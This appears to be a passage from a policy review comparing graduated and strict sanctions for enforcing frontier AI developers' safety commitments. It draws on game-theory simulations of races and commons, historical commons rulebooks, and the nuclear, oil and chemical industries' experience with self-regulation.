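A contribution benefits the player who makes it only if exactly two others contribute, because the third contribution is decisive. Otherwise, the money is wasted. When two others contribute, that player can pay 0.1 and keep 0.9 for certain, or pay nothing and keep 1 − r on average, so contributing is worthwhile if r is above 0.1. When r = 0.15, the gain is only 0.05. Cooperation is therefore hardest to sustain when the risk is low.

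In the simulation, cooperators contribute, defectors do not, and punishers contribute and also pay a tax to support an institution that fines every defector in the group. One punisher in four is enough to fund the institution. Under the strict policy, the fine is always 0.3, three times what a defector saves, and the tax is always 0.03. Cooperators benefit from the enforcement without paying the tax, so they tend to earn more than punishers and replace them, after which defectors return.

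Under graduated policies, the fine rises with the number of defectors. It is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−η(D − T))),

where D is the number of defectors in the group, T is the number the group can afford while remaining safe (one, in this case), and η sets how steeply the fine rises. Couto and colleagues compared strict fines and taxes, graduated fines with strict taxes, and graduated fines with graduated taxes. In a population of 100, players compared their earnings with those of others and tended to copy whoever was doing better, occasionally trying a strategy at random. The main measure was the proportion of groups that reached three contributors over the long run.

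At low risk, that proportion was more than three times as high when both fines and taxes were graduated as when both were strict, but the advantage was smaller at higher risk. Graduating only the fines produced more cooperators but hardly any more punishers, because enforcement was as expensive as before. With graduated taxes, punishers paid very little while nobody was defecting, so they could survive alongside cooperators and the institution was still there when defectors reappeared.

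Milder fines are only part of the explanation. To make the policies comparable, Couto and colleagues gave both the same average fine across all numbers of defectors. A graduated fine that is lower than the strict one for a lone defector must therefore be higher when most of the group defects. Under strict punishment at low risk, the population spends much of its time with almost everyone defecting, which is when the graduated policy is harsher.

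The policy also differs from Ostrom's in ignoring individual records. A player who has defected fifty times pays the same as a first offender in the same group, and a lone defector pays least. Fining a lone defector least is reasonable if the group can manage without one contribution. The table applies the formula, with η = 2.5 as in the main comparison, to such a group and to one that needs all four contributions. It shows each fine as a share of the highest fine the formula allows.

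| Defectors in the group | Fine if the group can spare one contribution | Fine if it needs all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 92% |
| 2 | 92% | 99% |
| 3 | 99% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

When one defection is enough to endanger everyone, the graduated formula becomes almost a strict sanction. Many AI risks may be of this kind. For example, if one developer fails to guard its models against helping with biological weapons, the safeguards of three others cannot make up for it.

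The simulation also lets the population keep playing after a loss. A group that fails loses what it had in that game, but its members start the next one with a full endowment. If the loss were permanent, a group that fell short in ten games at r = 0.15 would have about a 20% chance of surviving all ten (0.85¹⁰). The population reaches cooperation through many failures, which would be impossible if the harm were unrecoverable.

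Players in this model face a fixed risk, whereas AI developers have to find out how dangerous their systems are. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) drew the risk for each game at random from 0 to 1. They added players who give up some payoff to learn the risk and contribute only if it exceeds the level they tolerate. When learning the risk took little payoff and tolerance was low, these players raised cooperation and group success. When their tolerance was high, groups did worse than in a population without them. The simulation had no sanctions, but the result is relevant to the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own risk threshold. Testing may do little good if a company sets its threshold too high.

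### Neighbours and strangers

Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, found that strict punishment works better than graduated punishment in some populations. Players could contribute any amount from 0 to 1, then give up some of their own payoff to punish group members who contributed too little. Under graduated punishment, the penalty rose smoothly as the contribution fell. Under strict punishment, players who contributed less than the punisher's threshold received nearly the full penalty, while those above it received almost none.

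Shimao and Nakamaru simulated a population of 2,500 players on a square grid. In one condition, players formed groups of four with their immediate neighbours, and in the other, with players drawn at random from the whole population. Each simulation ran for a million generations, and the results were averaged over 50 runs. In the main comparison, average contributions without punishment stayed below 0.07 in both conditions. Punishment raised them well above this, but strict punishment did better among neighbours, while graduated punishment did better in randomly drawn groups.

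Neighbours who keep meeting come to expect similar contributions from each other. If one raises the minimum contribution it will accept without punishing, the others must contribute more to avoid punishment, and a steep penalty for falling just short gives them a strong reason to do so. Strangers' expectations vary, so a strict punisher often gives up the maximum amount of its own payoff to punish somebody it may never meet again. A graduated punisher gives up less in these encounters because it punishes fairly generous strangers only lightly.

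Frontier developers are few and deal with each other year after year, so they resemble the small, fixed societies in which Shimao and Nakamaru suggest strict punishment would evolve. However, the irrigators Ostrom studied also lived in such societies, and they relied on low fines. The simulation must be missing something that mattered in those villages. Uncertainty is a likely candidate, because the simulated players know exactly what everyone contributed and none has a failed crop to explain a lapse.

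Strategies also spread in an unusual way. A player with a low score is more likely to die, and a neighbour's offspring takes the empty place, so players can benefit directly from hurting a neighbour. AI developers might likewise gain customers when a rival is punished, which would make them keener to enforce the rules but also tempt them to accuse an innocent rival. In the mathematical version of the model, neither cooperation nor punishment evolved when players punished the more generous members of the group.

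### What punishment costs

In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024), the cost of the fines matters a great deal. Four players repeatedly harvest between 0 and 5 units from a shared resource. Each player keeps what it takes, but everyone loses an amount that grows with the average harvest. The group does best when everyone takes 2, but selfish players take 5 and all end up worse off. A simulated planner searches for the fines that produce the greatest total welfare.

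The players try different harvests and gradually favour those that have given good returns, rather than working out the best response to the fines. In some runs, a poor result from one harvest also makes them less likely to choose similar ones. The table shows the fines for taking more than 2, with 10 as the maximum.

| Who sets the fines | Harvest of 3 | Harvest of 4 | Harvest of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
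| Theory, for rational players who occasionally slip | 0.75 | 1.49 | 2.22 |
| Planner, players who do not generalise | 0.92 | 2.13 | 2.42 |
| Planner, players who generalise | 0.99 | 1.70 | 10.00 |
| Planner, players who generalise, fines shared out | 0.80 | 10.00 | 9.99 |
| Elected representatives | 2.92 | 1.75 | 5.53 |

Something like graduated sanctions appeared only when players generalised and the fines were lost to the community. Even then, the fines did not quite fit Zosh and colleagues' definition, which requires each increase to be larger than the last. When the planner could share the collected fines among the players, heavier fines no longer reduced total welfare, and the planner chose near-maximum penalties for all but the smallest offence. The fine for that offence stayed light because a heavy fine for taking 3 also made players wary of taking 2. A developer penalised heavily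 for publishing a flawed test report might similarly conclude that it is safer to publish less.

The planner's fines recovered about 91% of the welfare that selfish harvesting would have destroyed, whether or not the players generalised. The elected representatives' fines recovered 81%, although they oddly also punished people for taking too little. The fines that theory recommends recovered only 15%, because they were too small to stop players from experimenting with harmful harvests. The harshest fines changed behaviour fastest, and players almost never took 4 or 5 by round 2,000. That speed would be valuable where each large violation might cause a disaster, but even these players took large harvests before they learned to avoid them.

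According to Zosh and colleagues, the model in Iwasa and Lee's *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous* (2013) shows that graduated sanctions work best when people vary in how strongly they respond to payoffs and when false reports of their conduct are rare. One plausible reason is that if everyone responded alike, a single well-chosen fine could deter them all and nobody would pay it. When people vary, some will offend anyway, and fining them heavily for small offences is wasteful. Frequent false reports would undermine the scheme because the fine would no longer match the offence. Couto and colleagues note that the model omits the cost of punishing.

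Several levels of punishment do not always work better than one. In a 2015 simulation of crime and policing, *A double-edged sword*, some punishers spent more on sanctions than others. Over a wide range of conditions, this mixture left more criminals than uniform punishment did. It worked better only when the temptation to offend was low, because punishers could then safely spend less.

Graduation is useful in most of these models because it reduces the losses that punishment causes. It lowers the tax that punishers pay in the collective-risk game, avoids damaging clashes with strangers on the grid, and limits the welfare lost to fines in the harvest game. This is a good reason to punish minor lapses lightly, but a weak argument for leniency over the release of a dangerous model, since the losses from even a very heavy penalty would be trivial compared with the harm.

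*Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) models people who share a resource that can run down. It predicts that cooperation is most stable under moderate sanctions because very severe ones can drive partners away. Severe penalties may similarly lead AI developers to leave a voluntary scheme or rewrite their commitments, unless a law or a strong commercial interest keeps them in.

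### Penalties based on an offender's record

None of the simulations so far makes the penalty rise with repeated violations by the same player. Shimao and Nakamaru and Zosh and colleagues all leave that for future work. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review, expresses the idea as a penalty at time t that increases with a player's number of past violations:

S(t) = f(number of violations before t).

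*From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies a similar rule to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Each betrayal adds to a player's count, and the extra jail time is proportional to that count. The count can also fade over time, so old betrayals are eventually forgiven.

The review compares this kind of penalty with the "grim trigger", a game theory strategy in which one violation ends cooperation permanently. A single false accusation is then enough to destroy a working agreement. For example, five developers that are each checked four times a year will undergo 100 checks in five years. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a breach, the chance of at least one false finding is 63%. Permanent expulsion for a first offence would then be reckless, whereas graduated penalties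 leave time to correct the mistake.

This argument counts against permanent penalties more than against severe ones. A large fixed fine for every serious breach is also a strict sanction, but a developer fined by mistake can stay in the agreement, appeal and get its money back. The argument also counts less against temporary suspensions, although a developer suspended by mistake is harder to compensate.

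*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants shared a common resource and could sanction each other. Under the graduated rule, the severity of a sanction depended on how often the offender had broken the rules before. The experiment also compared rules that participants chose with rules that the experimenters imposed. Graduated sanctions produced more cooperation than strict ones in the long term, and the results partly supported letting participants choose.

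This supports Ostrom for the kind of resource she studied, one that people use repeatedly and can damage a little at a time. But the advantage that van Klingeren and Buskens report is long-term, and a society facing irreversible harm must first avoid that harm in the early rounds. An AI industry body could still apply the result to routine lapses, and the partial support for self-chosen rules is a modest reason to give developers a say in designing the penalties.

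People do not necessarily punish graver violations more severely when no rule requires it. In a 2016 field experiment, *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, passengers saw somebody commit either a small or a large norm violation. They felt angrier about the large one and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand, but about 14 to 15% confronted the offender in either case, with about equal intensity. With 404 observations, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about seven percentage points in how often people confronted the offender. If companies behave the same way, an industry body that wants heavier penalties for graver breaches should write them down in advance rather than rely on its members' indignation.

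### Voluntary commitments in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models enforcement in an AI race. Two developers compete over about 100 steps for a very large prize. At each step, a developer can act safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example). An unsafe developer risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

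If both developers act unsafely, they finish 1.5 times as fast but keep their gains with a probability of only 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster. They do better than two safe developers if

1.5 × (1 − p) > 1,

or when p is below about 33%. In a population where developers copy whoever succeeds, however, unsafe conduct spreads until p reaches about 78%. Between those two figures, developers would all be better off acting safely but race anyway.

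Han and colleagues first considered punishing every unsafe act by slowing the offender down. When punishment slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, it suppressed risk-taking even when the risk, p, was below 33%, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. They then let developers promise each other to act safely and punished only those who broke the promise. Most developers took risks openly when p was low. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers made the promise, kept it and punished those who broke it. At higher risks, most acted safely without an agreement. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers made promises and broke them. Punishment by an outside institution produced similar results.

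A developer can avoid all punishment in this model by refusing to promise anything. But refusing gives it no head start, because developers willing to commit will act unsafely toward any rival that refuses. Anthropic's conditional commitments, which apply only if its competitors do the same, follow a similar principle. The model therefore supports sanctions for broken promises if rivals can tell who has made a promise and who has broken one.

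In Han and colleagues' model, every breach reduces the offender's speed by a fixed amount. This penalty is strict in form, and they did not compare it with a graduated one, but they did vary its size. The larger penalty cuts an offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer. The smaller one cuts it to 1, which only cancels the offender's advantage. The smaller penalty discouraged unsafe conduct less in the middle range but also interfered less with beneficial risk-taking. A regulator could do something similar by delaying a developer's next release by at least the time the developer saved by skipping a test.

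In this model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If an accident could also kill people outside the company, the range in which risk-taking is "beneficial" would shrink and might disappear, and retaliating against a rival by acting unsafely would be much harder to defend. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, adds that existing models focus on winner-takes-all races and neglect the social setting, including institutions through which developers might cooperate on safety tests.

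Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar game. Each participant chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. A participant who won or tied could suffer a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs.

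In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each unsafe choice raised the risk of a setback by ten percentage points. The setback resembled a penalty that builds up with each offence, although nobody imposed sanctions. People still often chose unsafe development, and the 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly. Willingness to take risks in a separate task did not predict people's choices.

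Rivals' behaviour was a better predictor of participants' choices. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent had done so. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this effect was weaker and depended on how Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the data. They looked at these patterns after finding nothing in their planned comparisons, so the results should be confirmed in another experiment. If the patterns hold, a breach that everyone sees and nobody punishes could quickly lead others to commit breaches too, and a penalty that takes away the offender's lead may do more to discourage rivals from taking risks than one that only adds to the offender's expected losses.

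*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the same game to more than two companies and reports that frontier language models play it with more extreme strategies than people do. This is a reason not to use the models in place of human participants in tests of sanctions.

### When a disaster ends the game

In the simulations above that compare graduated with strict punishment, no single defection can end the game permanently. Groups in the collective-risk game recover their endowments, players who die on the grid have successors, and the harvesters can always return to the resource. The results therefore apply best to breaches that a society can survive many times.

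*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to the case of unrecoverable harm. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any moment, and its probability rises or stays the same as the gap widens. One firm's decision to race can therefore permanently end both firms' profits, though a disaster is not certain.

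The model has no regulator. The threat that a rival will respond to racing by racing too can be enough to keep both firms at a safe pace. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When the danger is high, only restraint can last. These results apply to strategies that depend only on how advanced the firms and safety research currently are.

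Firms that care only about profit may accept a great deal of danger before they prefer restraint. In the model, pacing together is worth at least as much to them as racing together if

h ≥ (1 − g) × k,

where h is the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing, g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, and k is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. Suppose that racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety research advances at half of full speed. The firms would then prefer to race unless the yearly risk were above 5%, which amounts to roughly a 40% chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the harm to society.

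*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, nearly all the reward goes to whoever first deploys a decisive technology, and a greater risk of shared ruin does not deter firms from racing. It even widens the range of conditions in which they deploy despite expecting to lose on balance. The results probably differ because the loser of the race has less at stake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind still earns profits that a disaster would destroy, whereas a firm that expects almost nothing if its rival wins has little reason to hold back. Threatening to withdraw future benefits would be equally weak against such a firm, however steeply the sanctions escalated.

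Neither model includes fines, warnings or a choice between graduated and strict sanctions. The only punishment in Fudenberg and Koh's model is to race in return, which raises the risk for everyone, so it is useful only as a threat that is never carried out. Secrecy weakens that threat. If a firm can develop a model internally for some time before its rival sees it, it can build a larger lead before the rival responds, which makes breaking away more attractive.

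## Field studies of commons and hazardous industries

Simulations can only show what follows from their assumptions. Records of real communities and industries show whether graduated sanctions accompanied success. But nobody assigned the sanctions at random, so it is harder to tell whether they caused the success.

### How often successful commons had graduated sanctions

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) draws 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems from 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles. It records which principles were present in each case and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. Only 36 cases had clear data on both graduated sanctions and success. The table compares graduated sanctions with four other principles.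 Its last column gives a measure of association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors who belong or answer to the community | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 0.79 |
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 0.69 |
| Monitors of any kind | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 0.59 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 0.47 |
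| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 0.40 |

Communities with graduated sanctions succeeded in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for those without them. But seven of the eleven features that Cox and colleagues examined were more strongly associated with success than graduated sanctions were. Monitoring by people who answer to the users had the strongest association.

These figures do not compare graduated sanctions with strict ones, because a community without graduated sanctions may have had uniform penalties or none. The direction of cause is also uncertain. One Indian study in the review found that guarded forests were in worse condition than unguarded ones, apparently because villagers hired guards and imposed more fines once a forest was already in trouble.

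Another study in the review looked at three forest communities in Maharashtra, India. All three had graduated penalties on paper, but only the successful one enforced them strictly. An AI industry body could likewise adopt an elaborate scale of penalties and never use it.

### The rulebooks of 24 European commons

In *Taking sanctioning seriously* (2021), De Moor, Farjam and colleagues doubt that graduated sanctions mattered as much as Ostrom suggested. They analysed the written rules of ten Dutch, seven English and seven Spanish commons, some of them more than six centuries old. To qualify, a commons had to have lasted at least 180 years (though they give an average lifespan of only 154 years for the English cases) and made or renewed rules in at least three different years. They split the records into individual rules and noted whether each carried a penalty, and what kind.

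| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that carried a sanction | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Sanctions that varied with the offender or the circumstances | 1% | 27% | 0% |

More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no penalty. De Moor and colleagues think this reflects self-government. Dutch users met, usually once a year, to write their own rules, and Spanish users took part in the village council, whereas English commons came under the local manor's courts. People who had helped to make a rule may have needed less threat of punishment to follow it. If so, this is mildly encouraging for AI developers, who write their own safety frameworks. But the Dutch farmers wrote one set of rules for everybody, while each developer writes its own.

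The low figures for graduated sanctions are weaker evidence against Ostrom than they look. De Moor and colleagues at first define such sanctions as rising with the number or severity of offences, but in their conclusion they treat them as depending only on repetition. They put penalties that depend on circumstances, such as a higher fine for an offence at night, in a separate category. Ostrom's wording includes the "context" of an offence, so some of the Spanish penalties would probably count as graduated under it.

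Rulebooks also reveal little about how leniently rules were enforced. The penalties of medieval Castellón would look severe to anyone who read only its rules. De Moor and colleagues acknowledge that informal sanctions left no trace in their archives. Their study shows that commons could last for centuries without written escalating penalties. But every commons in the sample was long-lived, so the study cannot show whether those with escalating penalties outlasted the others.

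Some Dutch commons wrote rules with penalties that rose for repeat offences. In 1621 the commons of Exel set a fine of 6 stuivers for each sheep above a farmer's allowance, twice that for a second offence, and an amount to be decided for a third. In 1806 Raalterwoold set a fine of 2 guilders for collecting manure without permission, 6 for a second offence, and 12 for every later one.

De Moor and colleagues conclude that commons kept graduated sanctions mainly for immediate threats to their resources. Their evidence comes from Coevorden, the Dutch commons that used such sanctions most, where 25 of 99 graduated sanctions dealt with unbranded horses, dead animals that owners had not buried properly, and neglected fences and ditches. A quarter of the sanctions in one commons is weak evidence for "mainly". Still, a neglected ditch or an unburied carcass is a precursor breach, because it may do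 no harm for weeks and then ruin a crop or infect a herd.

A Coevorden rule recorded in 1617 combined prior approval with graduated penalties. Nobody could put an animal on the common until an officially appointed smith had branded and registered it. An owner who ignored this paid 1 daalder. If the owner had still not complied eight days after a further warning, the fine was another daalder, and after a third warning the town confiscated the animals. The fines were mild, but confiscation removed the hazard. A similar rule for AI might start with a fine and a deadline when a developer misses an inspection, and end with the withdrawal of the model. Withdrawal would come too late if the model's weights were already public.

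Raalterwoold also punished concealment more heavily than the offence. From 1704, sworn officials who failed to report someone for grazing sheep or cutting turf in a protected marsh owed four times the offender's fine.

*Controlling the commoners*, van Weeren and De Moor's study of four Dutch commons, describes the cheapest method of control as setting limits before anyone used the resource. Having users monitor one another took more time, and formal monitoring and punishment were among the most expensive methods.

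### Resources that do not grow back

Unlike most resources on a commons, the peat that Dutch farmers dug for fuel effectively does not recover when left alone. *Comparisons of historical Dutch commons inform about the long-term dynamics* (Forsman, De Moor and colleagues, 2021) examined nine long-lived Dutch commons and found that those with more rules about peat and other subsoil resources also made more rules with sanctions each year. The correlation was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. There was no significant relationship for wood and other vegetation, which can regrow.

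De Moor and colleagues found something similar in their sample. In the Netherlands, the odds that a rule carried a sanction were about 2.4 times as high if it concerned the subsoil, but there was no such difference in England. Both studies draw on the same database, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The most likely explanation is that farmers knew they could not undo the loss of peat and did not want to rely on goodwill to prevent it. This supports attaching formal penalties to AI commitments where a mistake would be permanent. It does not show how severe those penalties should be, because Forsman and colleagues counted sanctions of every kind without comparing mild and harsh ones.

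Peat digging is also an imperfect parallel for unrecoverable harm. A family that dug too much destroyed a little of the bog for good, but its neighbours could see the hole and punish it while most of the peat was still there. Permanent losses that accumulate slowly leave time for a second and third penalty, but a single model release that helped somebody start a pandemic would not.

Forsman and colleagues also report that commons with more sanctioning lasted for less time, with a correlation of −0.74. Eight of the nine commons ended between 1830 and 1860, when Dutch law and taxation were encouraging landowners to divide common land, so how long a commons appears to have lasted depends mostly on how early its records begin. The correlation therefore doesn't show that sanctions shortened the lives of the commons. The two commons with the largest shares of subsoil rules, Exel and Dunsborger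 Hattemer, also had the two shortest recorded lives, and their peat may explain both patterns.

Sanctions made up 55% of rule-making in the first half of a commons' life and 26% in the second. Forsman and colleagues suggest that sanctions may have helped establish these institutions without being essential to maintaining them. AI safety commitments date only from 2023, so on this evidence they are at the stage when written penalties are most useful.

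### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In some industries, an accident at one company can ruin the prospects of all the others. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 threatened every American utility that owned a reactor. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a panel appointed by President Carter recommended a new industry body. This led to the creation of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

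INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant. The teams rate the plant and present their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. In the 1980s, the lowest rating was 5. A plant that does badly gets its next inspection sooner and extra visits in between. INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can do both.

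The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' (INPO) dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania are unusually well documented. Austin (1988), a letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, includes INPO's own history of the case. The table combines INPO's main steps with the NRC's.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
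| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and raises it with the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO inspects early and gives the plant its lowest rating |
| January 1986 | INPO's president writes to the chief executive that standards are "unacceptably low" |
| April 1986 | INPO sends a follow-up team, and its president meets the chief executive privately |
| June 1986 | The NRC fines the company $200,000 |
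| October 1986 | INPO inspects early again and raises the rating by one category |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| August 1987 | INPO's president briefs a committee of the company's board |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant its lowest rating again |
| January 1988 | INPO writes to the board and asks the company to share the letter with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |
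| August 1988 | The NRC imposes a fine of $1.25 million |

INPO's steps resemble the enforcement pyramid of Ayres and Braithwaite. INPO began with a private conversation, went over the chief executive's head when that failed, and finally involved outsiders with money at stake. The insurer already received INPO's inspection reports as a condition of cover. The co-owners were liable for part of the 1988 fine, the largest in the NRC's history according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

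More than two years passed between INPO's first warning and the shutdown, and another nine months passed before INPO wrote to the board. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so an industry body that moved at this pace would still be writing to the chief executive about a model after the company had replaced it several times.

The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional by working alongside them. The engineers found operators asleep on duty, told the company's managers, got nowhere and went to the NRC. Staff later described rubber-band fights and video games in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep. INPO had complained for years about poor supervision and attitudes, but it raised the plant's rating five months before the shutdown. The decisive evidence for closing the plant came from people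 who were in the room every day, not from INPO's inspections. This is a good argument for placing outsiders inside AI companies and protecting employees who report breaches.

The NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant although nobody had been hurt there. According to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the NRC no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. That standard allowed it to use one of its most severe powers against a precursor breach, without waiting for an accident or proving how likely one was. The NRC's earlier fine for a string of operators' errors had evidently not been enough.

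By late January 1988 the shutdown had cost the company a reported $58 million, according to a chronology by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. That was about 46 times the record fine that followed. Austin resigned on 3 February, three weeks after INPO wrote to the board that the plant was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and that nobody at head office had answered for it. By the time the company reported to the NRC on its preparations to restart, it had a new chairman and chief executive. INPO's letter probably hastened these departures, but it arrived when the company was losing money every day and needed the regulator's permission to reopen. The same letter would probably have had little effect on a company whose plant was still running.

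### The oil industry's missing institute

After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people and causing the worst offshore oil spill in American history, a presidential commission considered whether oil companies should copy INPO. National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Changing Business as Usual* describes how BP, which operated the well, had gone from one serious incident to another:

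- In 2000, its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had three potentially life-threatening accidents within two weeks.
- In 2003, a ruptured line flooded a North Sea platform with gas, which did not ignite. BP admitted breaking the law by letting pipes corrode and paid a $290,000 fine.
- In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people.
- In 2006, a corroded pipeline in Alaska leaked about 212,000 gallons of oil, and BP paid more than $20 million in fines and restitution.

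Different authorities in two countries dealt with these incidents, so BP did not face one set of escalating sanctions. Even so, the penalties after each incident did not prevent further incidents. The 2003 platform incident was a near miss, and the fine for it was trivial for a company of BP's size.

BP could also point to real improvements, reporting that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But investigators of the Texas City explosion found that managers had concentrated on injury rates, which mostly reflect slips and falls, and neglected the hazards that cause explosions. BP's record in the Gulf of Mexico was reportedly excellent until 2010, so sanctions based on its past offences there would have started at the mildest level. An AI regulator that counted late reports and missing paperwork could likewise overlook more serious hazards.

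The commission saw good reasons for the oil industry to police itself as the nuclear industry does. It wrote, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, that the whole industry's reputation depends on its "lowest-performing members". Oil companies also need the government's permission to operate and have more technical expertise than any regulator. The commission's co-chairman told reporters that a new body should add to strong federal regulation, not replace it. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* lists obstacles, including trade secrets and the risk that collective action by rival companies would break antitrust law, which is less of a worry for regulated utilities.

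### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with hardly any sanctions. Its reputation collapsed in the 1980s, particularly after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme with six codes covering more than 100 management practices, and made it compulsory for members. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but set no numerical targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year.

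The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but at the time of the main study it had never expelled one. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of the Responsible Care program cut toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used public data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

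Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, as were larger and better-known ones. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's pollution fell by nearly half over the period, but members continued at their earlier pace while non-members sped up.

When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though this test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The safest conclusion is that there is no sign the programme made its members improve faster. The study also does not prove that sanctions would have fixed this, since it had no comparable programme with sanctions to compare.

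King and Lenox's explanation is still persuasive. Membership made a company look respectable, and because nobody checked compliance, the company could keep that respectability without following the code. They call this a "smoke screen" because a common code makes good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. They also note that the chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation rather than a shared resource. Overfishing depletes fish stocks regardless of public opinion, but a trade association can sometimes repair its reputation through better publicity. A careless AI developer could get the same cover by signing a joint safety pledge.

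By 2002, the industry had responded by replacing its old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance.

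### Conditions that frontier developers share

Comparing the two industries suggests why graduated pressure had some effect in one and little in the other. The table also compares them with frontier AI.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Yes | About 180 companies | Yes, 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments |
| Right to inspect | Yes, through INPO | No, members assessed themselves | Mostly by the developer's consent |
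| Shared losses | Reputation, and fines shared by co-owners | Reputation | Mainly reputation |
| State backstop | The regulator can close a plant | None for breaches of the codes | Partial |
| Detectable precursors | Yes, for people on site | Partly, through public emissions data | Rarely from outside |

Frontier developers clearly meet the first condition, because there are few enough of them for each to know what the others have promised. Chief executives who meet regularly can also embarrass each other, as INPO's members could. But small numbers alone would not have been enough at Peach Bottom, where peer pressure had little visible effect until the plant closed.

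The most important gap is that outside testers of AI models usually have no right to inspect a company's internal records. INPO could insist on seeing the company's internal interviews about sleeping operators, and the company still refused at first. Without such a right, an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum would have to base its sanctions on what companies said about themselves, as Responsible Care did.

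Shared liability is also weak. Developers have a common interest in preventing disasters, because a disaster caused by one would hurt the reputation of all of them and probably bring stricter laws. But a developer doesn't normally pay part of a rival's fine, and it may win the rival's customers. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities. AI companies compete more like oil and chemical companies, so they have more reason to hide problems from each other, and a body that severely punished one of them could face an antitrust case from it.

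California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and governments have other ways to restrict a model. But frontier developers do not hold a formal operating licence like a nuclear reactor's, which the regulator can suspend until the company proves that it has changed. The regulator used that power at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant after years of polite warnings, and this led to a change of management.

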